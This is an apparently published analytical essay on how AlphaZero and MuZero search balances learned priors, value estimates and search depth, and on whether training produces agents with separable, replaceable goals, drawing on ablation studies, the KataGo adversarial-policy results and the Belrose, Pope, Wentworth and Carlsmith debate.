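Turner, Gwern, Belrose and Pope all make claims about how much the prior, the learned values and the amount of search contribute to a choice. For AlphaZero it is possible to calculate this. At each position, the search sends its next simulation to the action with the highest score:

score(a) = q(a) + c · prior(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here q(a) is the average value of action a so far, prior(a) is its probability from the policy head, n(a) is its visit count, N is the total visit count for all actions, and c is a constant that scales the bonus for little-explored actions.

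Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the resulting visit frequencies approximate the probabilities y that maximise

q·y − λ · KL(prior, y), where λ = c√N / (A + N)

A is the number of available actions. The first part, q·y, is the expected value of choosing actions with probabilities y. The second penalises departure from the prior, measured by the KL divergence, which is the sum over actions of prior(a) · log(prior(a) / y(a)). The penalty's weight, λ, shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the penalty matters less as the number of simulations, N, grows.

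The link between the two formulas comes from asking how much the quantity rises when y(a) increases slightly. The answer is q(a) + λ · prior(a) / y(a). If y(a) is the action's share of visits, with one extra visit for each action to avoid dividing by zero, this expression is exactly the selection score. Every simulation therefore goes to the action where one more visit would improve the quantity fastest. At the maximum, all the actions have the same score, α, which gives

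y(a) = λ · prior(a) / (α − q(a))

with α set so that the probabilities add up to 1.

*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) illustrates this with two slot machines that pay +1 or −1. One pays +1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, and the prior favours neither. The two selection scores gradually converge on 0.2, the better machine's average payout. The search never stops playing the worse machine, but that machine's share of plays shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

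AlphaZero's designers worked out the selection formula by hand, without this theory, so the search has been maximising an objective that nobody wrote down. That objective combines the value estimates, q, with a penalty for departing from the policy head's prior. The scoring rule doesn't appear in it, and can affect the choice only through q and, over the course of training, through the prior.

### A worked example

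Suppose the policy head gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but the search finds average values of 0.5 and 0.6, so the less likely action looks better. With c = 1.25 and the values held fixed, λ at 50 simulations is 1.25 × √50 / 52 = 0.170. The new probabilities add up to 1 when α is 0.689, so the second action gets a probability of 0.170 × 0.1 / (0.689 − 0.6), or about 0.19.

| Simulations | λ | Probability of the second action | Multiplier on its prior odds |
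|---|---|---|---|
| None (prior only) | – | 0.10 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.170 | 0.19 | 2.1 |
| 800 | 0.044 | 0.63 | 15 |
| 16,000 | 0.0099 | 0.91 | 93 |

These are the exact solutions, but real visit counts are whole numbers. Applying the selection formula step by step with these fixed values sends 9 of the first 50 simulations (18%) to the second action. Grill and colleagues proved that, if the exact solution stays constant, the visit shares differ from it by at most (A − 1) / (A + N), which is about 0.02 here.

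The second action overtakes the first in visits after about 400 simulations. In a match, AlphaZero plays the most visited move, so with the same network and values it would choose the first action after 50 simulations and the second after 800. The choice depends mainly on the policy head at 50 simulations and mainly on the value estimates at 800.

Design settings also change the balance. MuZero's version of c rises slowly with the number of visits, which would reduce the last figure in the example from 0.91 to 0.87. MuZero's rescaling of values has a larger effect. If 0.5 and 0.6 were the lowest and highest values in the tree, rescaling would widen the gap between them from 0.1 to 1, and the second action would already have a probability of about 0.85 after 50 simulations.

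The last column of the table is what a Bayesian would call the strength of the evidence, so Belrose and Pope's description of an objective as an update on the prior fits AlphaZero well, though not exactly. In a strict update the strength of the evidence doesn't depend on the prior, but in AlphaZero it does, through α. Reversing the KL term would give a strict update, with y proportional to prior · exp(q/λ). Belrose and Pope use this kind of penalty to treat reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference. It would leave the first action with only about 0.04% after 16,000 simulations, compared with AlphaZero's 9%. AlphaZero's search therefore gives up the prior much more slowly than a Bayesian would, though it does eventually give it up, as Gwern's argument requires.

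The search can take a long time to reach that ending when the policy head gives a move a very low probability. The example assumed that both values were available from the start, but a real search has to visit a move to estimate its value, and AlphaZero and MuZero give untried moves a starting value of zero. With a prior of 0.1, the search would first try the second action after about 30 simulations. With a prior of 0.001, it would take about 162,000, or about 44,000 with MuZero's rising version of c. Grill and colleagues list this among the method's weaknesses, because the policy head can't learn from the search to favour a move the search never tried. Silver and colleagues added random noise to the probabilities of the moves available in the current position, which makes neglected moves more likely to get a visit. But at the 800 simulations AlphaZero uses in training, a policy head that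 almost rules out a good move can still keep the search from finding it, which a cache would not do.

Grill and colleagues also tested their theory on a scaled-down MuZero that used the exact solution instead of visit counts to search, act and learn. In Ms. Pac-Man, the modified version was clearly better with 5 simulations per move but only slightly better with 50. The theory predicts this, because visit counts approximate the solution only crudely when there are few of them.

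They point out that the model-free algorithm MPO solves a closely related problem, improving a policy against estimated values while penalising large changes, so the boundary that Turner's 2023 note draws between model-free methods and planners is less sharp than it looks. A planner makes this kind of improvement before each action, without changing any weights, and gets its values from a search. This can bring the system closer to the true objective than training alone did if those values are accurate, or take it further away if they aren't.

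### When the values are wrong

Suppose that the value estimate of 0.6 in the example is mistaken and the second action is really worth 0.4.

| Simulations | Average result if 0.6 is correct | Average result if the truth is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (prior only) | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 800 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 16,000 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

More search helps in one case exactly as much as it hurts in the other. Turner's account would predict this of a system that optimises a learned evaluator.

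As AlphaZero's search tree grows, the search replaces its first value estimates with estimates from deeper positions, and eventually with the results of finished games. Frankston and Howard give a simple example of how search can correct a bad first estimate. A player can go left and receive 1, or go right and choose between −3 and 2. Choosing at random on the right would be worth −0.5 on average, so left looks better at first. With 1,003 simulations and no initial preferences, their version of the search values the right-hand path at 1.98 and chooses it with a probability of 98.4%. The search can reach every ending, so the true scores determine the choice, as Gwern says they will.

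The search is also better at correcting overrated moves than underrated ones. It visits an overrated move many times, so the move's estimated value soon reflects what happens afterwards. An underrated move gets few visits, so the error can last much longer.

Silver and colleagues offer another reason for confidence, which applies even when the search can't reach the end of the game. Traditional chess engines use minimax, which backs up the best outcome each side can force, so a single large error can determine the value of the whole line. AlphaZero averages many estimates, so errors tend to cancel out. If 100 positions all have a true value of 0.5 and the value head makes independent errors of about 0.1 on each, the average will typically be wrong by 0.01, while the highest estimate will be about 0.25 too high. Averaging helps less in long searches, where the visits concentrate on the moves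 with the highest estimates, and it doesn't help if the value head makes the same error on every position.

Researchers have known since the 1980s that deeper search can lead to worse decisions. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) reviews this work, which began with artificial games. In 2010 Dana Nau and colleagues found the effect strongest in games with many moves per turn, little similarity between the values of neighbouring positions, and an evaluation function with few distinct values. They found it wasn't widespread in real games, although it could occur in some parts of chess and some variants of the board game Kalah. So the outcome in the right-hand column of the table is possible, but it is probably the exception in chess.

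### KataGo's blind spot

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave, Belrose and colleagues (2022) tested how far search can make up for a faulty network. They attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which is trained much like AlphaZero. They trained adversaries to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, letting them query its network but not see its weights. These adversaries lose to human amateurs.

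One adversarial policy won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. The adversary then passed as well, which ended the game with KataGo behind on points under the scoring rule it had trained on. A search only has to look two moves ahead to find this loss. When KataGo searched with just 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, but it recovered to 88% when the adversary simulated that search exactly instead of assuming that KataGo played straight from its policy head.

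A second adversary exploited a deeper mistake. It got KataGo to build a large circular group of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
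| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search reduces the adversary's win rate, as Gwern would expect, but eliminating the weakness would take far more search than anyone uses in practice. The value head seems to make a similar mistake about many related positions, so averaging over them doesn't remove it. Retraining on such positions stopped the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won 47% of its games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 visits.

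KataGo could have lost these games because it aims to win but badly misjudges circular groups, just as easily as because it has some other goal. Its value head produces a single number that is both a prediction of the result and the quantity the search tries to raise, so we can't tell from its moves alone whether it has a false belief or a strange goal. A better clue is that when an AlphaZero-style search reaches the end of a game, it always uses the true result instead of the value head's estimate. This is a reason to regard the scoring rule, rather than the value head, as the search's objective, even though the value head determines most of the moves.

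### MuZero without the rule

Gwern's argument leads to a different conclusion for MuZero, whose search has no scoring rule that can overrule the value head. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that this kind of search converges on the best policy in single-player settings, and on the best result each player can force in two-player games. For MuZero, "best" means best according to its learned model. Searching deeper only replaces some learned predictions with others, which can also be wrong. If MuZero overrated the second action in the example, a search of 16,000 simulations would give that action about 90% of the visits, and only more accurate predictions deeper in the tree could reveal the mistake.

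During training, MuZero can still learn from the mistake, because it plays the overrated action in the real environment and its value targets then include the worse-than-predicted results. This correction comes from the reward function, outside the search, and only in situations the agent encounters. After training, the weights are fixed, so MuZero can make the same mistake in every game.

How much this matters seems to depend on the domain. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave trained systems up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training, and MuZero matched AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules. In Atari, MuZero's scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per move and then levelled off, which they tentatively attribute to a less accurate model. If they are right, the extra simulations optimised more thoroughly against MuZero's predictions without raising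 its actual scores, as Turner's account would predict. The scores could also have levelled off because many Atari games reward quick reactions more than long plans.

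## Experiments that weaken, remove or replace the planning parts

MuZero's levelling-off in Atari comes from an ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove, weaken or replace one component of a system and measure the change in performance. If performance drops, the agent was using the component. This ablation can't show whether training would have produced the component on its own, because MuZero's designers built in the tree search and the reward and value outputs. It can also miss planning in other parts of the agent. If MuZero plays well without its tree search, the policy head may be repeating answers learned from earlier searches, or the network's layers may be doing some lookahead themselves, and the score would look the same either way.

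Switching off search in a finished agent tests whether its next action depends on search (the steering test), while switching it off during training tests how much of the agent's skill came from search. The two experiments give very different results for MuZero.

### Switching off search in a finished MuZero

Longer search helps a trained MuZero much more in Go than in Atari, where the average score levelled off and then fell slightly when the search was made much longer. Schrittwieser and colleagues also cut the Atari search to a single simulation, so MuZero chose actions from its policy head alone. It still played well, and they suggest that by the end of training the policy head had internalised the benefits of search.

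In Ms. Pac-Man, however, MuZero's full search consistently outperformed its policy head when the researchers compared them at many points during training. This gap helps MuZero learn, because training continually moves the policy head towards the search's output. In Go the gap was much larger and persisted throughout training. MuZero's explicit objective therefore passes the steering test in both domains, but it affects the outcome far more in Go than in a typical Atari game.

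### Switching off search during training

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested what search contributes to learning by training a version of MuZero on Ms. Pac-Man with Q-learning, a model-free method. A Q-learning network estimates the total future reward of each available action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. They replaced MuZero's loss with a Q-learning loss and its value and policy heads with a single head for these estimates, then trained and tested the agent without search. They kept the network size and the amount of training the same.

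The Q-learning version reached the same final score as R2D2, the best earlier model-free agent, but it improved more slowly than MuZero and finished with a much lower score. For a sense of the gap, R2D2 scored about 42,000 points in Ms. Pac-Man in the full-scale results, and MuZero scored about 243,000. The researchers conjecture that search gives the network a stronger learning signal than Q-learning's targets, which are noisy and biased.

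This ablation removes the world model, the reward predictor, the policy head and the search all at once, so we can't tell from it which of them mattered. Ms. Pac-Man is also a favourable game for MuZero. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 Atari games, but in Q*bert R2D2 scored about 409,000 and MuZero about 72,000.

A milder ablation kept every component and reduced only the number of simulations during training. MuZero learned to play Ms. Pac-Man effectively with 6 simulations per move, too few to try all 8 possible actions. With more simulations, it learned faster and scored much higher.

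Jessica Hamrick and colleagues separated the contributions of search more carefully in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. MuZero uses search to produce the targets that its policy head imitates, to choose the actions that generate its training data, and to choose actions after training. They switched these uses on and off separately in eight tasks: two Atari games, a toy version of Ms. Pac-Man, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three simulated control problems. They trained each version ten times per task and scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

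| How the agent uses search | Median score |
|---|---|
| One-step lookahead for training targets, no tree search | 46.7% |
| Tree search for training targets only | 68.5% |
| Tree search for choosing actions in training only | 66.7% |
| Tree search for both, but not after training | 90.3% |
| Tree search throughout (full MuZero) | 100% |

Tree search during training adds a median of about 44 points to the one-step version, and search after training adds about 10 more. The planner therefore helps mostly by shaping the weights, and by the end of training the policy head can produce most of what the planner would compute without running the search. Only 9×9 Go and Acrobot, a control task where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, gained strongly from search after training. Even in Go and Sokoban, the policy head learned reasonably well from searches that looked only two steps ahead.

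The one-step version still contains a reward predictor and a value estimate, which supply its training targets. The experiment therefore measures how much deep search with an explicit objective helps, and the 46.7% is the score of an agent that still has such an objective.

Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether errors in the learned model explain why extra search helps so little. They let trained agents search with the real environment simulator, and 25, 125 or 625 simulations per move improved the median score by only about 2 percentage points. With the learned model, 625 simulations lowered the median by about 5 points. The main exception was Ms. Pac-Man, where the score more than doubled with the simulator. But the simulator gave the search an unfair advantage there, because it contains information a player can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible. For most of these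 tasks, then, an inaccurate model can't be the whole reason extra search helps so little. The policy head may already be choosing good actions, or the tasks may not need much foresight.

### Muesli

If search matters mainly in training, a designer might leave it out of the finished agent. In *Muesli*, Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) also removed deep search from training. Their agent learns a MuZero-style model that predicts rewards, values and policies up to five steps ahead, but it uses the model to look only one step ahead, and only when updating its policy. It estimates each action's value by adding the predicted reward to the discounted value of the predicted next state. When it plays, it samples actions directly from the policy head.

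The update moves the policy towards a target, which is calculated by multiplying each action's current probability by exp(advantage) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The advantage is how much better the action looks than the policy's average, divided by the typical size of such differences and limited to between −1 and +1. For example, if the policy gives one action a probability of 27% and the alternative 73%, and their advantages are +1 and −1, the multipliers are about 2.72 and 0.37 and the target probabilities are 73% and 27%. Hessel and colleagues proved that one target can shift probabilities by at most 46 percentage points. The update is nearly the strict Bayesian update that AlphaZero's search approximates, except that the size of each step is capped. Muesli adds an ordinary policy gradient, which is based on the rewards the agent actually received.

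On a scale where random play scores 0% and human play scores 100%, Muesli's median score across 57 Atari games was 1,041%, and the latest version of MuZero's was 1,047%. Both agents had similar networks and the same 200 million frames of experience. Each was trained only twice, with a standard error of 40 points, so the difference is too small to show which is better. An agent that uses its explicit objective only in training can therefore match one that uses it before every action, at least in Atari.

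In 9×9 Go, by contrast, Muesli won about 75% of its games against Pachi, a conventional Go program, but a comparable agent that learned and played with tree search did better. Hessel and colleagues closed part of the gap by adding tree search to a trained Muesli for its test games. This agrees with Hamrick's results, although the two groups started from overlapping systems and both took their evidence mostly from games and simulated control.

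Like Dreamer, Muesli passes the location test, because an engineer can point to its reward and value outputs, but fails the steering test. Its reward and value predictions supply the advantages that train the policy, so its success doesn't show that explicit objectives are unnecessary.

Learning to make long predictions also seems to improve the network's internal representation of the game, which the policy head shares. In ablations with a smaller network, Hessel and colleagues trained the model to predict only one step ahead instead of five, and Muesli's scores fell, even though its policy update never looks further than one step. Its scores fell more when the model stopped predicting policies. Better representations can't be the model's only benefit, because Muesli scored substantially higher than several older policy-update methods that Hessel and colleagues trained with a similar model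 attached.

### Search without the policy head

The ablations described so far remove the search and leave the policy head to act alone. Removing the policy head and keeping the search tests whether the explicit objective can produce good behaviour without a learned policy to guide it.

Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries actions in a fixed order regardless of the policy head's probabilities. They kept the trained value head and gave the search the real simulator, so every predicted state was correct. Performance dropped sharply with any amount of search. Sokoban has five possible actions, so with five simulations the agent tries each action once and takes the one with the highest estimated result. That agent did much worse than the policy head on its own. The researchers attribute the drop to the value head making larger errors about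 actions the policy rarely takes. A search that examines every action is likely to find one that the value head badly overestimates.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found a similar problem in the learned world model. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. To measure the model's error, they took a sequence of actions from a given state, added up the discounted rewards that the model predicted, and compared the total with the rewards the same actions earned in the real environment. This measure tests the reward predictor and the dynamics function together, but not the value head.

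Even for an agent's own behaviour, He and colleagues found that the model's error was close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily up to the longest horizon they tested, which was 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. A model that was value equivalent for that behaviour would have had no error at any horizon. They then evaluated every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and of 4 actions in the other two tasks. In all three environments, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take.

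They also saved copies of each agent during training and used each copy's model to evaluate the policies of the others. Each model was most accurate about the policy from its own stage of training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. This limits what planning can achieve, because a search can't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because 5 steps is too short for different policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

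He and colleagues removed the value head from the search to isolate the model's contribution to planning, and estimated the value of each new state by simulating random actions in the model. They then ran the search with the policy head's probabilities and again with equal probabilities for every action. With equal probabilities, the search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but much less well than a search using the true environment. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

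With the policy head restored, enough search with the learned model improved on the policy head alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Searching with the true environment allowed much larger gains. In Breakout, the search never beat the policy head. In another test on Cart Pole, the policy head steered the search towards action sequences on which the model was more accurate. The policy head therefore reduces the effect of the model's errors on the search, as well as speeding it up.

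Despite these failures, planning helped the ordinary MuZero agent, which keeps its value head. Full MuZero did substantially better than its policy head alone throughout training in all three tasks. Hamrick and colleagues found a smaller benefit after training in most of their tasks, perhaps because their agents' policy heads had less left to learn. He and colleagues speculate that MuZero's model helps mainly by giving the network a better way to represent policies and values. Muesli's results support part of that, as does a result on games with unfamiliar levels, where adding a model to a Q-learning agent achieved about two-thirds of MuZero's advantage. But He and colleagues tested only three fairly simple tasks, and their speculation fits Go poorly, because longer search makes MuZero much stronger there.

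Breadth-first search and He and colleagues' search both failed without the policy head's guidance. The first had a perfect simulator but an unreliable value head, and the second had an unreliable model and no value head. MuZero's objective is easy to locate, but its reward and value predictions are reliable only for behaviour close to what the agent already does. A critic such as Belrose or Pope could fairly take this as evidence that the designated component alone doesn't determine what the system pursues. This evidence is weaker for AlphaZero, whose scoring rule is correct for every finished game, however strange the moves.

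### What MuZero's hidden state keeps

A world model could stay useful after its goal changes only if it represents things the old goal didn't require. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) examined what MuZero represents by training it on tasks simple enough to plot. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to reach the top of a hill, and its position and velocity fully describe its state. The researchers gave MuZero a hidden state of only four or eight numbers and projected it into three dimensions.

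MuZero recovered much of the real map of positions and speeds, although it learned only from rewards. It also distorted the map by moving situations of similar value closer together. It placed two situations with nearly the same position and speed far apart when one car had enough momentum to reach the top and the other didn't. The recovered map is mildly encouraging for reuse, but the test was easy because position and speed both affect how soon the car reaches the goal. The experiment doesn't show whether MuZero would keep a feature that never affected reward.

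The same plots showed a mismatch between two ways of computing the hidden state for a given step of a journey. For the tenth step, the representation function can encode the tenth real observation, or it can encode the first one and the dynamics function can apply the next nine actions. A consistent model would give roughly the same result both ways. De Vries and colleagues repeatedly found that the two paths diverged, often into completely different regions of the hidden space. MuZero's loss doesn't require them to agree, as long as both lead to the right predictions.

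This could make it harder to give MuZero a new goal. Suppose an engineer encodes a picture of the printer and rewards the search for reaching that hidden state. If imagined states occupy a different region from encoded ones, an imagined path might lead to the printer without its hidden states ever coming close to the encoded picture. V-JEPA 2's planner, which accepts goals as pictures, depends on predicted and encoded states being comparable. The difficulty for MuZero is an inference from the plots, and de Vries and colleagues did not test new goals.

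The experiments tested two extra losses that make the hidden states more consistent. One pulls each imagined state towards the encoding of the matching real observation, and the other trains the model to reconstruct the observations. Neither helped in CartPole. In MountainCar, where the reward is rare, both sped up learning, the first more than the second, but every version reached the same final performance.

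The researchers then showed the agents a real observation only once every so many steps. All of the agents still solved MountainCar when they saw one observation in ten, so the model could support decent plans despite the mismatch. In a single run, one small version with the first extra loss succeeded even when it had to go 200 steps, the maximum length of an episode, without an observation.

### Changing the reward after training

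Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, came close to the replacement test by giving trained agents tasks with reward functions the agents hadn't seen. The tasks came from Meta-World, a collection of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as picking up or pushing an object. The physics is the same in every task, so mainly the objective changes.

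The researchers compared a Q-learning agent with no model or planner, MuZero, and a version of MuZero that also learned to reconstruct images. All three learned from camera images, training on 10 or 45 tasks for 50 million steps. The researchers measured how often each agent succeeded on new tasks before any training on them, and again after 10 million steps of training on them.

| | Q-learning | MuZero | MuZero with reconstruction |
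|---|---|---|---|
| **After training on 10 tasks** | | | |
| Training tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| New tasks, immediately | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| New tasks, after further training | 80.1% | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| **After training on 45 tasks** | | | |
| Training tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| New tasks, immediately | 10.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| New tasks, after further training | 78.1% | 76.7% | 81.7% |

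The immediate results measure how well each agent could work out the new task from the images and a short history, while its predictors still reflected the old tasks. They don't show a failure of the replacement test, because nobody gave the agents the new reward function or edited their reward predictors. MuZero did better than Q-learning, so planning helped somewhat, but both agents failed most of the time.

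Further training gives the agent the missing information by letting it experience the new rewards. Agents with earlier training learned the new tasks more efficiently than agents that started from scratch, though Anand and colleagues call this transfer weak. Transfer also occurred in the Q-learning agent, which has no separate reward predictor, so it doesn't depend on having one. Because further training adjusts all the weights, we can't tell from the final success rates whether the goal was separate from the rest of the agent.

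The version with reconstruction should have had an advantage, because its model, like Dreamer's, has to keep information about objects that never earned a reward. After further training, its success rates were a few points higher than MuZero's, but when Anand and colleagues measured how efficiently the agents learned over the whole period, they found that reconstruction didn't help and may have hurt. They conclude that a good world model isn't always enough for good generalisation. Hamrick and colleagues had earlier added reconstruction to MuZero and found that it made the model slightly more accurate but didn't change the overall pattern of their results.

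Reconstruction did change what information the model kept. On two video games, Anand and colleagues trained a separate decoder to turn ordinary MuZero's hidden states back into images, without letting the decoder affect MuZero's training. In the maze game Chaser, MuZero's current state contained the character's exact position, but its predictions of later states had lost it. With reconstruction, the model could follow the character over several steps. The character's position matters for scoring points, so MuZero's loss had failed to preserve some information that its own objective needed. This seems to be a weakness of learning from rewards alone, in addition to the information that a value-equivalent model omits by design.

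Anand and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak transfer, with different implications for goal slots. The model's learned features may be too specific to the training tasks, in which case its knowledge is tied to its old objectives. Or the model may have learned from too narrow a range of data, because an agent that is good at its training tasks gathers data mostly about those tasks. More varied experience could fix that without changing the agent's design. They also suggest that the main obstacle may be exploration, since the agent has to discover the new reward function even if it already understands the robot arm. If so, an engineer could remove the obstacle by giving the agent that function.

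A direct test would freeze MuZero's representation and dynamics functions, replace the reward output with one for the new task, and measure performance before any other part had adapted. The value head would still predict the old rewards, as it did in the Ms. Pac-Man example with the ghosts, so the next step would be to retrain the value and policy heads using only the frozen model. If the agent then matched one trained on the new task from the start, its world model would have carried over to the new task. If it did well only after the whole network had retrained, the old goal would have shaped the model as well.

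The results from He and colleagues suggest that the first version of this swap would do badly whether the engineer kept or removed the old policy head. If kept, it would keep directing the search towards actions that suited the old reward. Without it, the search would move into action sequences where the model is inaccurate. Retraining the policy head inside the frozen model wouldn't fully solve this, because the new policy would learn from the same inaccurate predictions.

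A designer can avoid much of the problem by choosing the training data with replacement in mind. Anand and colleagues mention a 2020 approach by Ramanan Sekar and colleagues, in which an agent explores without a task while it learns its world model and receives a reward function only later, so it has no old objective to bias its data. This might produce an agent whose goal is easy to replace. But the separation would come from how people arranged the training, so we would learn little from it about what gradient descent does when an agent learns its abilities and its objective together.

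## Theoretical arguments on whether training would separate goals from abilities

When developers don't design an agent's training to keep its goal replaceable, predictions about what gradient descent will do rest on theory and on experiments with small networks. Many of the arguments compare the resources a system needs to store one general method for pursuing goals with those it needs to store specialised answers for the goals that appear in training. The training conditions determine which takes fewer.

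### The price of a replaceable goal

In their AI Optimists essay, Belrose and Pope give two reasons to doubt that gradient descent would build a separate goal slot. One comes from the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that full separation is inefficient. An agent that could pursue any goal has to keep information that its current goal never uses, because another goal might need it. It also can't exploit the patterns of a single task or amortise solutions to recurring problems.

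The office robot shows how the memory needed depends on the number of goals. Suppose the office has 100 rooms in a 10 × 10 grid, with up to four doors each. A specialised robot that only goes to its charger can store the best door to take from each room, which needs 100 entries. A factored robot stores a map of where every door leads, which needs up to 400 entries, plus a search procedure that might need another 50. For one destination, the factored robot uses more than four times as much memory. But the specialised robot needs another 100 entries for each extra destination, while the factored robot uses the same map. The specialised robot needs 500 entries for five destinations and 10,000 for 100, while the factored robot still needs 450.

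Neural networks don't store routes as tables, so this arithmetic is only a rough guide. A network could store routes to neighbouring rooms more compactly because they overlap. Planning would then start to save memory later than the fifth destination.

Planning also takes computation, and having more goals doesn't reduce the amount. The factored robot may have to check hundreds of doors before each move, where the specialised robot looks up one entry. AlphaZero's search can call its network hundreds of times per move, while the policy head alone needs one call, and the ablations of MuZero suggest that outside Go this search often improves performance little once training is over. If a system must act quickly, training would tend to favour stored answers, even when a planner would take up less space.

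Millidge concludes that full separation is not the outcome to expect by default. This makes it less likely that training would produce an agent that could pursue every possible goal equally well, but an agent might still be able to switch between some goals, as TD-MPC2 does between 80 tasks.

### Joint training and separate parts

Belrose and Pope's other reason is empirical. They write that training a whole network end-to-end for a particular task is generally better than building it from separately trained, reusable modules. But a jointly trained network can still have a separate part for the objective, as MuZero does.

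John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, replied to the essay with a similar objection, pointing out that evolution shapes whole organisms at once, yet organisms are very modular. One of the essay's authors answered that the concept of modularity is too vague to be useful. The location, steering and replacement tests avoid some of that vagueness, and applying them shows which part of Belrose and Pope's conclusion their premise supports. Joint training lets a system's parts adapt to one another, as MuZero's world model adapts to one reward function. This is a reason to expect jointly trained systems to do badly on the replacement test, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they will have an identifiable objective.

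The premise also applies only to training "for a particular task". Carlsmith thinks that training a system for thousands of tasks would favour a different kind of reasoning. He says people have a "repurposable instrumental reasoning engine", and he expects AIs that match human performance on diverse tasks to have one too. In his view, the need to adapt to many environments favours explicit reasoning about means and ends, while the need for speed in a narrow range favours rules of thumb like the bond trader's.

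Carlsmith expects even somewhat superhuman AIs to rely partly on rules of thumb, because every real system has limited resources and a limited range of training environments. His example of a narrow system is AlphaStar, DeepMind's AI for the strategy game StarCraft, which adapts its play in ways that reliably help it win but is otherwise brittle. He also suggests that a chatbot could earn much of its reward through local habits, although some requests would need flexible reasoning. Varied training tasks therefore favour a general reasoner only if they differ too much for a collection of habits to cover them.

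### Search as a compression of many answers

Wentworth also argues that training would favour a general method. In his reply to Belrose and Pope, he claimed that goal slots should appear for the same reason that neural networks generalise at all. He had developed the argument two years earlier in *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022). By general-purpose search he means a process that takes in a goal from a broad class and returns a plan for achieving it, without having to try out complete plans one by one. For example, someone with a full calendar who needs to go to the grocery store might first look for a free hour, then choose any shop near where they will be at that time.

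Wentworth's argument starts from a puzzle about generalisation that Belrose and Pope also describe. Caballero and colleagues trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems, and it learned to solve problems it hadn't seen. Vastly more functions give the right answers to only those 992 problems than to all of them, but training found a function close to addition.

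Wentworth explains this by the number of weight settings that produce each solution. A solution that needs fewer weights leaves the others free to vary, so more settings produce it. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and each can take ten values. A solution that fixes 500 weights leaves 10⁵⁰⁰ possible settings, while one that fixes 450 leaves 10⁵⁵⁰, or 10⁵⁰ times as many. The figures of 500 and 450 weights are the sizes of the two office robots at five destinations. If training tends to find solutions with more settings, it will favour search once the tasks are varied enough to make search the more compact solution.

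Ivan Vendrov, commenting on Wentworth's post, disputes that training favours compact solutions. He believes that networks generalise because training with weight decay favours solutions with a low L2 norm, which measures the overall size of the weights. The last term of AlphaZero's loss, c‖θ‖², is a penalty of this kind. A short solution can have a larger norm than a long one. For example, the squares of four weights of 2 add up to 16, while the squares of a thousand weights of 0.1 add up to only 10. Vendrov also argues that if large networks had many free weights, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but performance dropped dramatically when models were shrunk by more than about a factor of two.

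Lucius Bushnaq replied that a solution would be very common even if only half the directions were free, and that the free directions may not line up with individual weights that engineers could delete. He also had mathematics suggesting that a solution takes up more space when the network uses fewer and smaller independent features, which would make the two accounts of generalisation roughly equivalent. Vendrov said he would change his mind if this were shown. The dispute is therefore partly about unfinished mathematics, and the strength of Wentworth's argument depends on how closely compactness is linked to what gradient descent finds.

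Vendrov's other objection concerns the structure of the network. Search is appealing partly because it can solve a problem by applying the same procedure to smaller problems, but this saves memory only if the network can run the same weights repeatedly. A feedforward network runs each layer only once per input, so it needs a separate copy of the map and the search procedure for every step it looks ahead. The most distant rooms in the office are 18 moves apart, so the network could need 18 copies.

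| Destinations | Entries for stored routes | Entries for map and search, reused at every step | Entries for map and search, one copy per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 450 | 8,100 |
| 5 | 500 | 450 | 8,100 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 450 | 8,100 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 450 | 8,100 |

Search starts to save memory at five destinations if the network can reuse its weights, but only at 82 if it can't. MuZero can reuse them because it applies the same dynamics function at each step. A transformer, the design behind most language models, uses each layer once for each token (a short piece of text) it writes, so it can reuse its weights only by writing out intermediate steps. Belrose and Pope add that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. They use this to argue against scheming, but it would also be a reason to doubt that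 networks run long internal searches.

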